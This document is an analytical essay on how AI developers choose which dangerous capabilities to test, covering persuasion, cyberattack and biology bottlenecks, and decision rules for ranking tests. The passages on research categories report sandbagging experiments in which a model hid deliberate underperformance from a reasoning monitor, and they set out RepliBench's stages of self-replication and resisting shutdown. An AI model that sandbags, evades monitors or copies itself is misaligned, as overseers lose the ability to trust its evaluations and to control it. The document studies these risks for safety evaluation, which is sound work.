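OpenAI seems to apply its severity criterion more leniently to self-improvement than to persuasion. It includes self-improvement because of harms that might follow several steps later and that nobody can predict in detail. A successful propaganda campaign could also lead to severe harm several steps later, for example by bringing to power a government that starts a war. OpenAI could reply that faster AI research leads more directly to dangers that already meet its bar, such as new pathogens. That may be true,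 but OpenAI would need to compare the two paths to show it, and its published reasons for dropping persuasion don't do so.

### Persuasion, dropped and restored

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It argued that strong persuasion was rare because it took a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, and that a model could make it almost free. It set out four levels of risk:

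| Level | How persuasive the model's output is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | About as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a talk with a typical stranger |
| High | As persuasive as someone who can change the direction of a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

The top two levels would be hard to test. Nobody can run an experiment in which a model changes a country's direction, and the 2023 document didn't explain how evaluators would recognise the ability in advance.

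OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for inclusion and that many of them needed solutions at the level of a whole system or society. It did not say which criterion they failed, but its reference to the framework's specific definition of severe harm suggests it was severity. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would handle these risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

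Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

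An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously defended the decision, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion does have both good and bad uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories, and a model could presumably use some of the same skills to promote one. But OpenAI tracks vulnerability discovery even though it also helps both attackers and defenders.

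Karnofsky had already identified a problem with relying on usage rules. If the main AI companies forbid political persuasion, only people willing to break the rules or steal a model's weights will use models for it, and they may gain a systematic advantage in elections. Allowing everyone to use models for persuasion would avoid that but could make it easier to turn money into political power. He also saw persuasive ability as a warning sign that a misaligned model might manipulate a company's staff into weakening its protections, a risk that rules for customers would not reduce.

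He admitted that the damage from a manipulated election is hard to put into dollars. He included persuasion anyway, because the harm seemed at least plausibly large enough and because he could describe a concrete test. Campaign researchers have already estimated what it costs to change one vote through television advertising or door-to-door canvassing. Evaluators could ask an expert in persuasion to design the best possible campaign with a model, try it on volunteers, and compare the cost per changed vote. If canvassing cost $100 per vote and the model's campaign cost $5, the model would be 20 times as cost-effective. (The dollar figures are invented.)

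Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google kept the level in the next version, which it published in April 2026 according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In that version, Google lists manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks as one of three areas of misuse, though it still calls the level exploratory.

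Google DeepMind (2026) also described a way to measure manipulation with human participants. Researchers first record each person's attitude to a topic, then randomly assign people to a comparison group without AI, a model with explicit steering or a model without it. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, survey them and explain the experiment to them. The design measures both how well manipulation works and the model's propensity to attempt it.

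The study design answers much of the complaint that nobody can test persuasion before release, but it is less useful for judging severity. A change of attitude after one conversation may fade within weeks, and in a real election other people are campaigning for the opposite view. To judge whether a model could swing an election, evaluators would also need to know how many people it could reach, how long the effect lasts and how opponents respond. Real influence campaigns could supply some of that evidence, but only after somebody has begun to misuse a model.

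In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time as a systemic risk in a legal framework written partly to meet the EU's rules, with influence operations and election interference as examples. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the 2025 decision still stood.

The same company leaves persuasion off one list and includes it on another, and the simplest explanation is that the EU's code requires developers to consider manipulation. New evidence about persuasion doesn't explain the difference. Neither does the legal framework's lower bar for deaths and property damage, since a manipulated election need not kill anyone or destroy any property. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues counted severe disruption to the social and political order as extreme harm, and persuasion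 could pass a filter that used their definition. The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as severe, and more experiments on persuasion won't resolve it on their own.

### What the criteria can miss

**Measurability.** OpenAI requires that a capability be measurable, which is practical because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But this requirement favours dangers that are easy to test, and what a company can measure depends partly on how much it spends and whom it asks. A government laboratory could study nuclear capabilities that OpenAI can't, and Google has developed experiments on manipulation. Karnofsky's criterion is less restrictive, because he asks only for a description clear enough to guide the design of a test.

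Companies could decide separately whether a capability is dangerous and whether they can measure it. If they can't measure a dangerous capability, they could ask someone else to test it or adopt some protections without a test, as OpenAI does when it trains models to refuse questions about nuclear weapons. Protections adopted without a test would sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily, so they make most sense where few legitimate users would be affected, as with requests for help designing a bomb. They make less sense for persuasive writing, which advertisers and charities rely on.

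Requiring a capability to meet all five criteria helps keep weak candidates off the list, but it can also exclude dangerous capabilities, even when assessors are usually right. Suppose a capability truly meets all five criteria, and assessors have a 90% chance of recognising this for each one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets on the list is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so assessors would wrongly drop about four in ten such capabilities. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, which would change the exact figure, but the filter would still exclude some capabilities that meet every criterion.

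Of OpenAI's criteria, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the most likely to exclude slow dangers. For example, a model might gradually make people more dependent on it or more hostile to their political opponents, without any single terrible event. OpenAI can reasonably argue that people have time to notice slow harms and respond, so testing before release matters most for harms that leave no time to respond or can't be undone. This argument works well for fraud, because victims notice missing money and complain. It is less convincing for manipulation, because people may not know they have been manipulated, and the officials who should respond may owe their positions to the manipulation. A slow harm could still meet the criterion if it were irremediable, but assessors would have to recognise that before the harm happened.

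In 2023, OpenAI compared a model's help with weapons to existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. Since 2025, it has measured the help a model gives novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, and its legal framework uses the same date. This comparison becomes more artificial every year. Evaluators who recruit novices in 2026 will struggle to find people who have never learned anything from an AI model, and they can't give a control group the internet of 2021.

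A worse problem with a moving baseline is that small increases can add up without any one of them prompting a company to act. If 10% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with 2021 tools, and four successive models raise the rate to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, each model adds only five percentage points over its predecessor. The company might never find a large enough increase to act, even though the fourth model has tripled the 2021 success rate. Karnofsky also fixed dates for some of his comparisons, using the abilities of top weapons experts in 2023 and the pace of AI progress from 2022 to 2024.

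The fixed baseline is right for deciding whether frontier AI has created a danger that belongs on the list. A company also needs an up-to-date comparison to decide how much danger one more release would add. If a rival's freely available model already gives novices the same help, restricting a new model may achieve little. OpenAI allows for this by considering other companies' releases when it judges its safeguards. It can relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if it announces the change, finds that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Some critics expected this clause to encourage a race to the bottom. Their concern is reasonable, because a company under commercial pressure would be judging whether the conditions were met.

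### A second tier for capabilities that fail

OpenAI's research categories soften the all-or-nothing character of its filter. They cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. Some need better threat models or tests. Others wouldn't cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against tracked dangers. Besides working on threat models and tests, OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists a possible response for each category:

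| Research category | What the model could do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests from how it would in real use | Find a way to bring out its full ability, or assume a cautious upper limit |
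| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain resources | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage protections | Require safeguards that withstand this if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or secretly speed up nuclear weapons work | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

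The second tier has led to useful tests. For GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI told the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had sandbagged. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had sandbagged.

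Evaluators have good reason to test some capabilities because they can make other test results misleading, even though a filter based only on direct harm would exclude them. For example, a model that can sandbag, or hide its abilities during testing, could make the results for every tracked category misleading.

OpenAI still has to do much less for categories in the second tier. A model that reaches High in a tracked category must have adequate safeguards before release, but no score for sandbagging or replication automatically stops a release. OpenAI can move a research category to the tracked list. It has said that autonomy and replication could qualify in future, but it has set no deadline for deciding.

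OpenAI also didn't use the second tier for persuasion, which it removed from the framework in the same revision that added nuclear weapons to that tier. The tier's research categories would have suited persuasion well, because the threat model was disputed, the tests were immature and the possible harm was large. Placing it there would have committed the company to working on the threat model and the tests without claiming that persuasion already met the criteria.

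## Breaking a harmful outcome into steps to find the capability that matters

A category that passes a filter, such as "cybersecurity", is still too broad to test. A model might write excellent phishing emails but be unable to find a flaw in a bank's software, and a single cybersecurity score would hide the difference. Evaluators usually narrow the category by choosing a harmful outcome and the kind of person attempting it, then listing the steps that person must complete. They estimate how hard each step is without a frontier model and test the model on the hardest step.

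### From a category to a test

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this procedure to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. They use theirs to argue that an AI model isn't good enough at hacking to add serious risk. Each threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the one they develop furthest, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

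Evaluators can divide the ability to carry out a cyberattack into two abilities, finding security flaws and exploiting them, and use a set of capture-the-flag puzzles as the proxy task for each. They also need to know how well non-experts and early-career security professionals do on the same puzzles with only an internet search. If non-experts using the model can match the professionals, the argument that the model is safe fails.

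The comparison with an internet search is meant to isolate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that the open web and the scientific literature already contain a great deal about biological weapons. A model that accurately repeats this material is unlikely to change what an attacker can do, unless it finds it much faster. They therefore look for questions that people can't answer with ordinary search tools.

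They also group their questions by the task an attacker would be trying to complete. A model could fail 75% of a large set of questions, while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. The overall score would look reassuring, and evaluators would notice the problem only by looking at the results for each task.

The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of outcome. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) pairs medium-impact biological and chemical weapons with attackers of low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons with highly skilled attackers. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* focuses on a lone attacker. It identifies three technical barriers that now make such an attack very unlikely, and proposes capability thresholds that would indicate when AI had eroded them. One threshold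 is an AI "lab coach" that could teach specialised skills. It adds that misuse by states needs a separate analysis.

### The arithmetic of a chain

If an attack fails whenever any one of its steps fails, its chance of success is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

where p1 is the chance of completing the first step, p2 the chance of completing the second, and so on. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model of this kind for biological risk, in which an actor has to pass through N steps between forming an intention and causing an event.

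Take an extortionist who wants to lock a company's files and demand payment. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Most that perfect help could multiply the total |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and study a target | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Write software that locks files | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Find an unknown flaw and get in | 0.1 | 10 |
| Spread through the network unnoticed | 0.7 | 1.4 |
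| Collect the ransom and avoid arrest | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the extortionist about a 3% chance of success. If a model raises the probability of the first step from 0.9 to 0.99, the total rises only to 3.3%. If it raises the probability of the third step, finding flaws, from 0.1 to 0.5, the total rises to about 15%. Even if a model made the other four steps certain, the total would be only 10%. An evaluator with time for one test should therefore test whether the model can find flaws. Once models can do that reliably, collecting the ransom becomes the hardest step, and the evaluator needs a different test.

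The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Differences in skill among attackers break this assumption. Suppose half of all attackers are experts with a 0.9 chance of success at each of five steps, and half are amateurs with a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the experts complete all five steps 59% of the time and the amateurs almost never do, so the true rate is about 30%, roughly ten times higher. Evaluators can avoid much of this error by specifying the attacker's skill level before they estimate the chance of success at each step.

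Evaluators also have to ask whether an attacker can retry a failed step. An attacker with a 10% chance of completing a step has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A low success rate is therefore a serious obstacle only when failed attempts are expensive, slow or likely to expose the attacker. A model could remove such an obstacle just by making each attempt cheap.

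### Other routes and other attackers

The extortionist may not need an unknown flaw. If tricking an employee into revealing a password works 80% of the time, the whole attack's chance of success rises from 3% to 24%. Getting better at finding flaws would then help this attacker little, because they would use the password anyway. It would still help against a company where a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Evaluators who write down only one route can pick a bottleneck that attackers avoid by taking another.

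The bottleneck also depends on who is attacking. Ackerman and colleagues contrast a small extremist cell, whose main difficulty is acquiring and weaponising any biological agent, with a government, which may need help with industrial-scale production or with creating something new. They add that some steps aren't biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. A model can help with those steps without any biological capability.

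The number of steps affects which attackers are most dangerous. *Who Should We Fear More* assumes that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak. In its model, a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of a biological event, but as the number of necessary steps falls, the most likely perpetrator can quickly become a weak one.

Suppose a harmful outcome takes ten steps. One well-funded group has a 90% chance of completing each step, and 1,000 amateurs each have a 30% chance. The group succeeds 35% of the time, while the chance that even one amateur succeeds is about 0.6%. If a model completes seven of the steps for its users, the group succeeds 73% of the time, but on average 27 of the amateurs succeed. Most of the danger would then come from the amateurs rather than the group.

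### Where a cyberattack costs the most

Records of real attacks can replace some of the guesswork about which steps are hard. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Attackers sought help with tasks such as researching a target's staff, writing more persuasive emails and finding sensitive documents in large collections.

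The Google DeepMind team used these and other incident records to select seven types of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They include phishing, ransomware and other malware, and attacks through previously unknown flaws. The team then divided the attacks into seven phases, using a standard scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

To find the bottlenecks, they studied detailed accounts of past breaches, then surveyed ten of Google's offensive-security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and NotPetya. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take if a typical Google security expert repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total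 cost.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Builds the malicious software | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting foothold | 2 of 13 | 3% |
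| Command and control | Directs the software remotely | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 of 13 | 18% |

The 10% threshold is low enough that if an attack's cost were spread evenly across its seven phases, each would account for about 14% and count as a bottleneck. In practice, 34 of the 91 phases met the threshold, or about 2.6 per attack. This usefully narrows the choice, but evaluators still have several candidates.

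The costs of an attack's steps add up, while their probabilities of success multiply. A model that did all the weaponisation for free would make the average attack 36% cheaper, a much smaller change than a fivefold rise in the chance of success. But an amateur may be unable to complete the weaponisation phase at any price, and estimates based on a Google expert don't capture that. The cost figures can help estimate how many more attacks capable criminals could afford, but evaluators need success rates for less skilled people to determine who could newly carry out an attack.

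Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottleneck skills, and it solved 11. Later models are much better, as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs of Zero Energy show, so the total is out of date, but the differences between skills are still informative. Gemini solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, such as avoiding detection, but only 11% of those in gathering information and 6% of those in exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators had paid a lot of attention to exploitation and too little to evasion and keeping a foothold.

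Some of that spread may reflect how hard the particular challenges were. Even so, a model may be better at an advanced skill than a basic one, which is a reason to be careful with a shortcut that Goemans and colleagues suggest. They propose testing at least the attacks that need the least sophisticated skills, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be worrying elsewhere.

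The 12,000 attempts also reflect only what attackers tried with the models they had, so they can't include uses that became possible later. To account for this, Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their set of attacks, much as statisticians update the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, and to measure how far AI lowers the cost of those attacks.

### Self-replication, stage by stage

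When the model is the actor, the hard steps may differ from those a human would face. RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AISI, breaks self-replication into stages. The model has to obtain a copy of its own weights, get computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep its access to them. In some tasks it must pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

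The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model that averages 60% across the stages of self-replication may complete the whole chain much less often. The leading models were good at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. Suppose a model's success rates for the four stages were 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average would be 60%, but the chance of completing the whole chain would be only 4%. If the last rate rose to 0.5, the average would rise to 70% and the chance of completing the chain would rise fivefold, to 20%. Evaluators who want early warning should therefore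 watch the weakest stage more closely than the average.

Real replication would be harder than the tests because a model would have to carry out the stages in sequence, undetected. But the results are more than a year old, and models may no longer struggle with the stages they were weak at in 2025.

### Starting from the worst biological outcomes

Evaluators could break almost any biological accident or crime into steps, but they don't have time to do this for all of them. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with the capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, or to a similar event among animals or plants. A transmissible disease can keep spreading and overwhelm health systems, while the harm from a toxin or a disease that doesn't spread stays limited, even if it kills many people. Pannu and colleagues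 acknowledge that biosafety officials usually give more attention to smaller, more common risks.

This ordering works within biology, where the possible outcomes differ enormously in scale. Comparing a rare pandemic with a more likely cyberattack requires a way to rank whole categories, which this ordering doesn't provide.

Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to test general capabilities instead of a model's knowledge of particular pathogens. Governments have long regulated biology through lists of named organisms, which are easy to follow. But biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous trait can turn up in something that isn't on any list, and the list can make people feel safer than they are. Davis similarly objected to point scenarios.

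Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) make an earlier version of the argument in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, which criticises tests of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". They call the question ambiguous and too narrow, and it is hard to apply to models that work with genetic data instead of language. They took the barriers to misusing biotechnology identified in a 2018 National Academies report, such as gaps in scientific knowledge and the difficulty of large-scale production, and matched each one with developments in AI that might lower it. This gives evaluators a list of candidate bottlenecks that experts drew up before modern language models existed, so the strengths of those models can't have influenced it.

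Designing a test for a barrier is harder than identifying the barrier. Checking whether a model's biological design works would normally require making it, which could cause an accident. Pannu and colleagues report that this risk prompted the US government to request "peaceful proxy" evaluations. They write that an ideal proxy would measure the capability accurately while keeping the risk of an accident as low as possible. A careful decomposition can also identify an important capability for which no suitable test exists. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) left out autonomous biological research and the use of specialised biological tools because there were no standard benchmarks, although it recognised that both could greatly help an attacker.

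### From a written plan to a finished experiment

A proxy task is useful only if success at it predicts success at the real task. The best check of this so far comes from biology, because researchers there have tested novices both on written tasks and in a laboratory.

Models greatly help non-experts write plans for laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

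The institute did not publish the interval's level (such as 95%), the number of participants, or the success rate in either group. Without the success rates, readers can't tell how large the difference between the groups was. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the other group did, but if only 1% succeeded, they would mean less than 5%.

The institute's graders score such protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Its staff checked selected protocols in a real laboratory, so the scores have some basis in practice. But the study measured whether people could write protocols, not whether they could follow them.

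Another study without lab work, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, supports the same conclusion. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent making a virus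 from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The virus was a safer stand-in that can't replicate by itself and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

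The trial could have missed a real benefit from models. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

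Still, the results suggest that success on paper doesn't carry over fully to the laboratory. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 25% of the group with models would have finished, or 19 people instead of 4. That is 3.8 times the rate in the internet group, which is above the trial's 95% confidence interval for this ratio (the upper limit is 2.62). The low end of the protocol study's interval would imply a ratio of 2.5, just inside the trial's interval. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and probably different models.

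Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Yet it didn't finish the core sequence more often. If the steps were independent, getting more people through the early ones should have produced more successes at the end. The models may have helped some people start who then lacked the manual skill to finish. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices can plan an experiment unaided, and that 6 of those have the manual skill to complete it. A model that helps another 40 people plan will produce no extra successes if none of them have that skill. The trial had too few successes to confirm this explanation, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly argues that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

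Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in text. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, which required analysing genetic sequences.

The trial also suggests that experts can badly misjudge how hard the steps in their own field are, so evaluators should measure how unaided people do before deciding which step to test. Growing cells was much easier for novices than the researchers had expected, although people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

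Neither kind of study covers the whole path to harm. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and paid volunteers may try less hard than a determined attacker. Many volunteers also made little use of the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends analysing the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of relying on tests of what models know.

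The trial's models are now more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on biology tasks they carry out themselves, found that models already match or exceed experts on some of these tasks. A novice could also avoid doing the lab work by hand. Pannu and colleagues note that researchers can pay to use automated laboratories remotely, and that general-purpose models have shown some ability to direct laboratory robots. If robots can do the lab work, planning may become the bottleneck again, and written tests would then be a better measure of the danger.

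### Routes that nobody wrote down

Evaluators can only break a route into steps if they have thought of it. A model might fail every test based on known attacks and still enable an attack that skips the tested steps. Ackerman and colleagues accept that unexpected routes are always possible. They add that attackers may be more motivated than benchmark designers to find these routes, and that, to their knowledge, no benchmark designer has ever planned or carried out a biological attack.

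Evaluators can reply that many new routes will still include familiar steps. Someone who invents a new kind of cyberattack probably still has to study the target and avoid detection, so tests of those abilities remain relevant. But these tests help only where the new route shares a difficult step with the old ones.

Evaluators can also test the outcome without prescribing the steps, as AISI did in Zero Energy. Testing only the planned steps there would not have shown that models could use the path opened by the router fault. But when a model fails an outcome test, the result doesn't show which step stopped it, so evaluators need step-by-step tests as well.

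Goemans and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers test the model on conventional attacks before release. For novel attacks, they monitor how people use the model, watch for new threats elsewhere, revise the safety case when something changes, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that no language model had yet led to a novel kind of cyberattack, but that is less reassuring after the autonomous intrusions of 2026.

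They also list ways this plan could fail. An attack could do its damage before anyone notices, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a popular model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model.

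## Ranking candidates when their likelihood is unknown

An evaluator who has filtered the candidates and found their bottlenecks may still have ten tests worth running and time for three. Ranking them by expected harm, the probability of each harm multiplied by the damage it would do, is hard because nobody has long records of pandemics or cyberattacks that depend on an AI model. Insurers can calculate expected harm for house fires because they do have such records.

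Even a sensible ranking by likelihood and damage can lead to poor preparation. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When COVID-19 came, the preparations for influenza had not allowed for people without symptoms spreading it. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any risk that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. If they underestimate a risk's probability, it can be left out of the assessment altogether.

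### Four rules for choosing between tests

Some rules for choosing under uncertainty need no probabilities. Suppose an evaluator can run only one of three tests. Test A covers a skill that matters in one kind of attack, test B covers a skill that many attackers need, and test C is useful mainly against a different kind of attack. The table shows how much harm each test would avert in three possible futures by prompting the developer to add safeguards in time. All the figures are invented.

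| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted in scenario 1 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Harm averted in scenario 2 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Harm averted in scenario 3 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Expected harm averted, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | **54** | 38 | 9 |
| Expected harm averted, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 18 | **32** | 28 |
| Worst result (maximin picks the highest) | 0 | **20** | 0 |
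| Largest regret (minimax regret picks the lowest) | 60 | **50** | 90 |
| Averts at least 20 in every scenario | No | **Yes** | No |

Under the expected-harm rule, an evaluator who thinks scenario 1 has a 60% chance should choose A, and one who thinks it has a 20% chance should choose B. If neither can show that the other is wrong, the rule doesn't determine whether to choose A or B.

**Maximin** selects the option with the best worst-case result. Here that is B, which averts at least 20 in every scenario. Because the ranking depends only on the worst case, a test that averted 21 in every scenario would rank above B, even though it would do far worse than B in two scenarios and only slightly better in the third.

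**Minimax regret** ranks options by their largest regret, smallest first. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best option would have achieved there. B's largest regret is 50, in scenario 1, where it would avert 40 and A would avert 90. A's largest is 60, in scenario 3, so B ranks first. Oddly, a new candidate can reverse the order of two old ones. If someone proposed a test that averted 110 in scenario 1 and nothing elsewhere, B's largest regret would rise to 70 while A's stayed at 60, so A would rank above B.

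Under the **good enough everywhere** rule, the evaluator sets a minimum and keeps every option that reaches it in all scenarios. Only B passes with a minimum of 20, and no option passes with a minimum of 25, so the evaluator needs to justify the choice of minimum.

Evaluators can also vary the probabilities to see where the choice changes. Suppose they always split the remaining probability equally between scenarios 2 and 3. Then A is best if scenario 1 has a probability above 37.5%, C is best if it is below about 11%, and B is best in between. Two people who put the probability at 15% and 35% should therefore both run test B, even though their estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

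Robust decision making looks for options that do acceptably well under many assumptions instead of very well under one set. In its retrospective, RAND advises analysts to help policymakers hedge, which it considers more valuable than final refinements for the expected case. Planners should also expect to change course and decide early which signals would prompt a change.

B wins under most of these rules because it averts some harm in every listed scenario. But a choice can be robust only to the scenarios that planners have thought to include. If they added a fourth in which B averted nothing, its worst result would fall to zero and it would no longer be good enough everywhere.

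### What a test is worth

A test averts harm only if somebody acts differently because of the result. Decision theorists therefore measure the value of information by how much it reduces a person's expected loss, assuming the person makes the best use of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes this definition and notes that the value can never be negative, because the person can always ignore the information.

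Suppose a model with a certain capability will cause harm of 1,000 if its developer releases it without safeguards, and that safeguards costing 20 would prevent all of it. Without a test, the developer should install the safeguards if the chance that the model has the capability is above 2%, because 2% of 1,000 is 20. Suppose also that a test detects the capability in 80% of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that don't.

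If the chance is 1%, a developer without a test should skip the safeguards and accept an expected loss of 10. Among 1,000 such models, 10 would have the capability. The test would catch 8 of them, miss 2 and give 99 false alarms. The developer would pay 2,140 for safeguards on 107 models and suffer harm of 2,000 from the two that the test missed. The average loss would be 4.14 per model, so the test saves about 5.9 per model.

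If the chance is 5%, a developer without a test should install safeguards on every model, at a cost of 20 each. With the test, the developer installs them on only 135 of the 1,000 models but suffers harm from 10 that the test missed. The average loss falls by 7.3 to 12.7, this time mostly because the test shows where safeguards are unnecessary.

If a model has a 50% chance of having the capability, the test doesn't help the developer decide whether to install safeguards. About 18% of the models that pass still have the capability, far above the 2% at which safeguards become worthwhile, so the developer should install them whatever the result.

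| Chance that the model has the capability | Best expected loss without the test | Best expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 20 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

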